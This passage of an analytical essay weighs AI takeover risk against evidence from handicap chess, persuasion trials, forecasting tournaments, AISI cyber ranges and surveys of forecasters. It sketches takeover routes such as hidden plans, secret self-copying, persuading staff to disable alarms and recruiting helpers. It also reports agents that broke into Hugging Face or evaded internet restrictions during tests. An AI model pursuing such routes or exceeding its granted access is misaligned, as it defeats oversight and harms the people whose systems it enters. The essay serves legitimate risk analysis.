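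Leela still loses at larger handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for handicaps of up to a queen and two rooks. In the discussion of it, someone who had played perhaps 15 games of chess in their life describes playing Leela without its bishops and knights. They won after about nine attempts, in 40 minutes. They think Leela is strongest when there are many possibilities to search, and once it had only a few pieces left, they could check each of its possible moves for danger.

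titotal was therefore right that a large enough handicap beats any amount of skill, but badly wrong about how large it has to be. He had measured one program that was playing for the wrong thing. Leela's results don't mark the limit either. The collector of the data expects moderate further gains, for instance from a program that studied each opponent's past games to learn which mistakes that person makes. Even the best programs have obvious gaps. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position that a person can see is a draw, because the side with extra pieces has no way through. Stockfish thinks that side is winning. It would still beat any human in an ordinary game.

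### What chess leaves out

Handicap chess is an analogy, and like the conquistadors it has to survive a list of differences. Five of them affect how much skill is worth:

| In chess | In a conflict with an AI | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are fixed | Either side can find a move nobody had thought of, and governments can change laws or cut off electricity | Mostly the AI, if it is better at finding such moves |
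| Both players see the whole board | The AI can hide its plans, and people can hide their safeguards | The AI, until someone notices it |
| The players take turns | The faster side can act many times before the other responds | The AI, except where both have to wait for physical work |
| Nobody else can join in | Both sides can recruit people and other AIs | People at first, though the AI may win some of them over |
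| Neither side can gain pieces unseen | The AI can earn money or copy itself in secret | The AI |

titotal accepts that most such differences help the more intelligent side. His answer is that the difference in resources could also be far greater than a queen. If people caught the AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers. Critics replied that a clever AI would not let people know there was a fight until it had gathered what it needed. In odds chess both players know that the game has started and can see exactly who is ahead. Whether people would find out in time matters more than any figure from the chessboard.

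Some readers argued that skill matters more in more complex games. They said it doesn't matter in noughts and crosses once both players know the game, but matters a great deal in chess, so it should matter even more in the real world. But the real world involves far more chance. A better player's advantage may show only over many contests, and a single contest might decide a struggle for control. The chess results can't show whether skill would matter more in the real world, because chess has no random events.

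People have also had centuries to learn how to use an extra rook, but nobody has fought an AI for control of anything important. Humanity might therefore use its advantages more like Kaufman's eight-year-old than like a master. Chess players can learn from defeat, as Xiong did after his first day and titotal did over some 50 games at rook odds, but humanity might not get another chance after a successful takeover.

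People would not have to win outright, though, since staying in control would be enough. In the discussion under Kaufman's post about Nakamura, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo reports drawing 5 of 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds and losing the rest. In several of the draws, he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth until the moves repeated. The program's settings helped him, because Leela is set up for an opponent good enough to score half the points and often accepts a draw when it is behind. A draw also ends a chess game, whereas an AI held to a stalemate could keep looking for a way to win for as long as it was running.

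## Measured abilities of current AI systems

Chess leaves nothing to chance, so the side that calculates better usually wins. Taking control of a country would depend more on predicting what people will do and on changing their minds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

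Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that luck limits how well anyone can do such tasks. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will call about half its tosses correctly, and a superintelligence that could not see the toss would do no better. They think many important tasks involve a lot of luck, and that trained people already perform close to the best possible level. If they are right, AI has little room to outperform trained people at these tasks. They also think games are a misleading guide to AI's advantages, because extreme speed seldom matters as much elsewhere.

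Their distinction between capability and power would still matter even if both predictions failed. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on what people let an AI use as well as on what it can do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their argument, describes a long causal chain between a more capable AI and its effects on society, because the benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argued that even capable systems can't wield power until people and institutions make choices that allow it. That is usually true, but an AI that can break into other people's computers may get access that nobody chose to give it.

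### Persuading strangers by text

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, funded a direct comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were randomly assigned a partner and were not told whether it was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

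Hackenburg and colleagues chose their human persuaders for skill or experience. They ran an online tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters came back for a second attempt. A coaching tool showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

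| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs shifted opinion by about 13 points on average, while the researchers' best estimate for any individual human was 9.9. Among participants who started out against a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

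Most of the AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

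An AI may out-persuade a champion debater by giving more arguments, not better ones. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters outside games. However, the experiment's rules held people back by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

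The fourth experiment used real money. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

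### From a pound to a betrayal

All of this falls far short of controlling people. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and had no reason to be wary. They lost nothing by agreeing more strongly with a proposal, and the most they could give away was a pound they had just received.

Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier experiments of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily, so a small donation does not show whether AI could talk them into something dangerous. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have refuted the common summary of it, that AI won't persuade much better than trained humans, but they have not tested the prediction itself.

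A takeover might require an AI to persuade an engineer to disable an alarm, even though the engineer could go to prison for it. The engineer could take a day to think and ask a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that AI may have no advantage over someone the audience already knows and trusts. They also note that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that platforms can block it.

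An AI looking for helpers would not need to persuade the average person. If one person in 10,000 would agree to rent servers for a stranger, an AI that asked a million people would find about a hundred helpers. The other 999,900 or so would refuse, and some of them would report the request. Average shifts in opinion do not show how many people would agree to such a serious request, or how many would report it.

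### The Metaculus Cup

Forecasting tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim more closely. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs public forecasting tournaments, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds.

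The leading entries are language models with extra software around them. Some developers have several models investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also give a model only the information available on some past date, check how well it forecasts what happened next, and adjust its instructions. They can repeat this test on the same events, whereas a human forecaster would remember the results.

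In forecasting too, much of AI's advantage is speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes AI doing research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The author thinks AI still has worse judgement than people, but also that judgement matters less when a forecaster has time to look up the history of every part of a question.

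"Parity" in the July result means that the difference between AI and skilled humans was too small to detect statistically. *Tetlock Among the Machines* also compares tournament results to exhibition matches, because the tournaments are not strict head-to-head contests. Three AIs finishing in the top five is less likely to be a fluke than a single AI winning. But if the three were built on similar models and read the same news, they may have made the same lucky guesses.

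Some AI forecasters also bet on their predictions. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but it is poor evidence of skill because most of the top performers in any large group of gamblers owe their results partly to luck. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had made 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio since June. That is a more believable measure of skill, but a few months is too short to show much.

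*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion false or soon to be false. That is premature for forecasting. If trained people already forecast nearly as well as chance allows, AI should catch up with them and then improve little, and so far it has only caught up. The prediction will become doubtful if AI wins the next few tournaments by growing margins. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as revolutions. A season of ordinary questions includes too few of these events to test that.

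### Forecasts a plotter would need

An AI planning a takeover would need to answer conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Examples are what a company's directors would do if the AI asked for more computers, or how a government would react to a power cut. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, describes AI as equal to or better than the best humans at standard questions, the kind used in tournaments, but unproven at conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on standard ones. Experts at the institute think AI has since improved but still trails the best superforecasters.

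To choose between actions, an AI has to know what each one would cause, and even a correct conditional forecast may not provide that. Towns with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, so a forecaster who learns that a town has hired more can correctly expect more crime there, but it does not follow that hiring police causes crime.

Forecasters can rarely check answers to questions about causes, because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch the result. Researchers could use it to measure how much worse AI is at these questions than at ordinary ones, though real governments are harder to predict than simulated ones. An AI would not need perfect answers if it could correct its course as events unfolded.

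### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI can take them over without human help. In April 2026 it used The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version did better and became the first model to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower.

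Those two networks had little or no defence, and AISI gave the AI a foothold inside them. AISI's newest exercise, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published at the start of December.

| Exercise | AI model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts |
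| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AIs were watching for intruders and responding to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security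 team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

These results support takeover forecasts more directly than the results on persuasion or forecasting. Karnofsky's worry about poor computer security, for example, looks better founded than it did in 2022. But the exercise ends when the AI gains control of the target. An escaped AI would then have to stay hidden, perhaps for months, on computers whose owners could notice the extra load or replace the machines.

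AI agents have also reached real systems without permission. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents and began containing them. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. These cases show that agents can get access nobody meant to give them, and that companies can be slow to notice. They leave open whether agents could use that access to control anyone, or keep it once people tried to remove them.

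### Beginners in a laboratory

AI has had more difficulty with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with unfamiliar laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on a set of biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of the time.

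Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI may have helped a little. People with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

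Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Beginners have trouble spotting such mistakes and may not discover them until an experiment fails days later.

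At the time, the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Those tests do not measure most of the manual skill and everyday familiarity that laboratory work requires.

The trial is out of date because it used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. It also measured what AI could do by guiding beginners. Someone attempting a takeover with an AI's help might hire experienced technicians, and an AI running an automated laboratory would not need to explain each step to a beginner. In both cases, some experiments would still fail for reasons nobody had written down.

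### Proofs need no laboratory

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled by Epoch AI, the organisation behind the capabilities index. The best AI score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

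The 97.6 per cent in mathematics and the 5.2 per cent in the laboratory were measured more than a year apart, so together they don't show that AI can do anything except physical work. When the biology trial took place, AI was also solving only about one in twenty of the mathematics problems. A fairer comparison is between the laboratory tasks and the written biology tests of the same year, which shows a smaller gap.

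There are still good reasons to expect faster progress in mathematics. A failed proof attempt uses only computing time, and the AI can practise on a huge scale where Lean can check the result. Network attacks share some of these advantages, because testers can reset a simulated network. Even persuasion allows some practice, since Hackenburg and colleagues ran nearly 19,000 conversations in about seven months.

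Proving theorems does not give an AI much power directly, because a proof cannot force an army to surrender and mathematical skill does not guarantee skill at persuasion. It could help with breaking codes or writing more efficient software, and a system that can find a long proof may also be good at planning.

### From these systems to much stronger ones

Estimating what a superintelligence could do from these results requires extrapolating far beyond the systems tested. Recent trends are an unreliable guide even over short periods. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on were well ahead of that faster trend. Over two years, task length would increase eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. AISI says its trend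 line is not a prediction.

Long tasks also make progress look sudden. If an AI has to get all 20 steps of a task right, it will succeed in about 1 per cent of attempts when it is 80 per cent reliable at each step, 12 per cent when it is 90 per cent reliable, and 82 per cent when it is 99 per cent reliable. A steadily improving AI can therefore go quickly from failing a test almost every time to passing it almost every time. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy and its successors always did. The low completion rate in the biology trial could rise just as abruptly, because the core tasks also involved many steps.

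Other abilities, such as persuasion, may level off. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the AI in the persuasion experiments sent six replies totaling about 1,800 words, which would take an adult reading at 240 words a minute more than seven minutes to read. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points to the AI's effect. If each further tripling added the same amount, the next 4 points would require more than 110 claims, or about eight a minute, which is more than most people could take in. A much faster AI would therefore gain little by making more claims. It would need to choose better claims or return to the same person many times, and nobody knows how much either would help.

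The tests also become too easy as models improve. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes a human expert about 12 hours, and by May 2026 two models could complete nearly all of the longest ones. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on an AI's ability. AISI can build harder networks and plans to add active defenders, but a takeover would also involve voters, soldiers, rival AIs and the owners of power stations, and no laboratory can include all of them in a test.

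## Forecasters' probabilities and their calibration

Tests cannot settle how likely an AI takeover is, so any estimate has to rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people with good forecasting records, hoping that those who were right about elections and wars will also be right about AI. How much to trust them depends partly on whether anyone can measure skill at forecasting events like a takeover.

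### Scoring a forecast

Researchers check calibration by measuring what share of a forecaster's predictions came true at each level of confidence. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

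The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain scores:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on each forecast, and lower is better. The person who always says 30 per cent averages 0.21, while someone who says 90 per cent before every wet day and 10 per cent before every dry one averages 0.01.

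Forecasts of rare events are hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a 1 per cent chance. About one should happen if the forecaster is right, and about five if the true chance is 5 per cent, but two would not be very surprising in either case. The Brier score also penalises this error only slightly. Saying 1 per cent when the true chance is 5 per cent worsens the average score by 0.0016, whereas saying 70 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent worsens it by 0.04, or 25 times as much.

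The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises overconfidence severely, and a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. But like the Brier score, it is poor at detecting forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other rounds anything below 1 per cent up to 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

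Extinction adds a further problem, because any score that survivors work out will favour whoever said zero, however large the risk really was.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in 2023. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100 or later.

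According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of discussion and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the distant questions, so for those they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. This method has worked in some practical settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid policies, but it rewards agreement with others whether or not they are right.

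| Caused by AI before 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |

The AI experts disagreed with each other even more than with the superforecasters. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction at 12 per cent or higher and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or lower, a difference of at least 48-fold. The experts' and superforecasters' medians differed eightfold. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

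Larger surveys have not produced steadier estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group, asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording probably doubled the answer. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

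### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in spring 2023, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, most of them recommended by Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

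The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The size of the gap also doesn't measure how divided experts are in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly.

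The study also did not directly measure beliefs about takeover. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that ruled over billions of people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their figure because they had come to think a takeover outside this definition was more likely.

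| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human thinking in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
| AI this capable exists by 2100 but is not in wide use | 20 per cent | 4 per cent |
| The world economy grows by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070 | 2 per cent | 43 per cent |
| AI kills more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1 per cent | 32 per cent |
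| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first row matters most for the argument about magic, because it shows that almost everyone in the study expected AI to out-think people at nearly all valuable work this century. The sceptics mainly doubted what would follow. The last row comes closest to describing a takeover, because it requires AI to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen. Some participants thought this might be good, however, so the dates do not show when people expected a takeover against human wishes.

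### What the sceptics doubted

The participants disagreed partly about the power of AI. Several sceptics thought that a highly intelligent AI would still need good robots to gather resources in the physical world, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also expected that many important tasks would still need people even after AI could do more than 95 per cent of human mental work, as has happened with self-driving cars. The concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems, or through people it bribed or blackmailed.

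The sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. One sceptic gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Another calculated that more than seven million subsistence farmers would survive in Papua New Guinea alone. Some concerned participants answered that an AI could first reorganise the world so that few people lived out of reach, and that a human's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too. But remote survivors can explain only a small part of the gap between the groups. Their probabilities that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity still differed 32-fold, and an AI could do that without reaching the most remote people.

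Other disagreements had little to do with the power of intelligence. The sceptics thought that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to kill people, while the concerned group expected many different goals to do so. The sceptics also trusted governments and companies to respond once AI began to do harm. The concerned group pointed to climate change and nuclear weapons as evidence that the response might be too weak.

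### How the world usually changes

Rosenberg and colleagues found a more general difference in outlook underlying these arguments. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy humanity, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something much cleverer.

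A forecaster's starting point determines what needs explaining. Sceptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four such things, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of going wrong. Two people who agree about every item could still give probabilities of disaster almost a hundredfold apart, because the probability is 0.8 per cent if all four must fail and 76 per cent if one failure is enough.

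On one call, a sceptic with the alias Blake said that the world is too complicated for theories about AI to come true as written. Wesley, a concerned participant, asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He could not see why nearly all the unforeseen outcomes should be good. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats unpredictability as a reason for confidence, but it does not show that most unforeseen outcomes are bad. Wesley's example was that randomly rearranging the universe's atoms would leave no humans, which has little to do with how societies change.

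The two sides' forecasts were closer over longer periods. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, the median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance of such an outcome within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

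The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The most promising was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely. If there were no such finding before 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop only from 25 to about 23 per cent. The researchers expected that learning whether the finding had occurred would close about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

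Even an economic transformation might not resolve forecasters' disagreement about the risk from AI. Ten of the 22 participants said that growth above 15 per cent a year would make them more worried about a catastrophe, eight said less worried and four said it would make no difference. Those who would worry less argued that AI can produce so much only if people have learned to control it.

### What had happened by 2025

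By the time of its follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
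| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in either group did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

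The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their concern about the long-term risks, and found almost no correlation. This was a weak test because it used only 38 questions, many about things that change slowly or rarely happen, and the groups differed little in accuracy. It could have missed a link between forecasting skill and views about extinction.

Trusting the experts more because they did better on AI would raise the average extinction risk to at most 3 per cent, the figure for complete trust in them. Trusting the two groups equally gives 1.7 per cent. The experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. If the four results count as a single surprise, since they all came from the same wave of progress, a reader who began with equal trust should now give the experts about 72 per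 cent of the weight, which raises the average to 2.3 per cent. This adjustment assumes that people who are better at predicting test scores are better at predicting extinction, which nobody has shown.

### From test scores to power

The underestimates do show that AI reached some milestones sooner than these forecasters expected. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, a decade too late. This should worry the sceptics somewhat, because several of them relied on AI taking a long time to become dangerous. One said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century. The median sceptic put the wider set of bad outcomes at 7.6 per cent before 2100 and 12 per cent in the century after that. If everything they expected happened a hundred years sooner, most of that 12 per cent would move into this century, and their figure for 2100 would be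 nearer 20 per cent.

But faster progress on exams does not resolve their doubts about robots or about how people would respond. The same forecasters overestimated progress in two technologies that require a lot of physical equipment. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. These results fit the sceptics' view that building things takes longer than people expect, but two technologies are far too few to establish a rule, and neither had the help of a superintelligence.

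### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

The first method is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. They say that no suitable reference class exists, because extinct animals and the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend in deaths caused by today's AI would probably imply a very low risk, but only from today's AI.

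The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know roughly how much rarer larger impacts are, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no accepted theory of this kind for AI.

The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement, supported by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land, even one with an excellent record on elections. They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. Someone who cannot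 decide between 0.01 and 1 per cent gets the best expected score by saying about 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the lower figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against precise numbers, but parts of it are one-sided. They mention that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, then leave those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI. That political view doesn't make the risk any smaller. They also say that if governments must listen to someone, it should be the superforecasters, because domain experts have done worse in past research. But the two groups did equally well on the tournament's resolved questions, and the experts did better on AI. A reader commenting on the essay also points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase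 it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking forecasters for more than one number, because a single guess hides how much they don't know. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Their best guess for the chance of rolling a star might be one in three. But the true chance could be as low as one in six, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as four in six, if they all do.

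A forecaster could give a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe on the basis of solid evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest pointing away. Another could give the same figure while regarding 99.6 per cent of the matter as unknown and splitting the remaining 0.4 per cent one to three. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and still differ 250-fold in their original probabilities, because the sceptics saw far more evidence against one. This fits the sceptics' habit of treating slow change in the past as evidence about the future. However, the study did not ask participants how much they thought they knew, and Lohn accepts that their answers would also have been guesses.

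### Deciding without a reliable number

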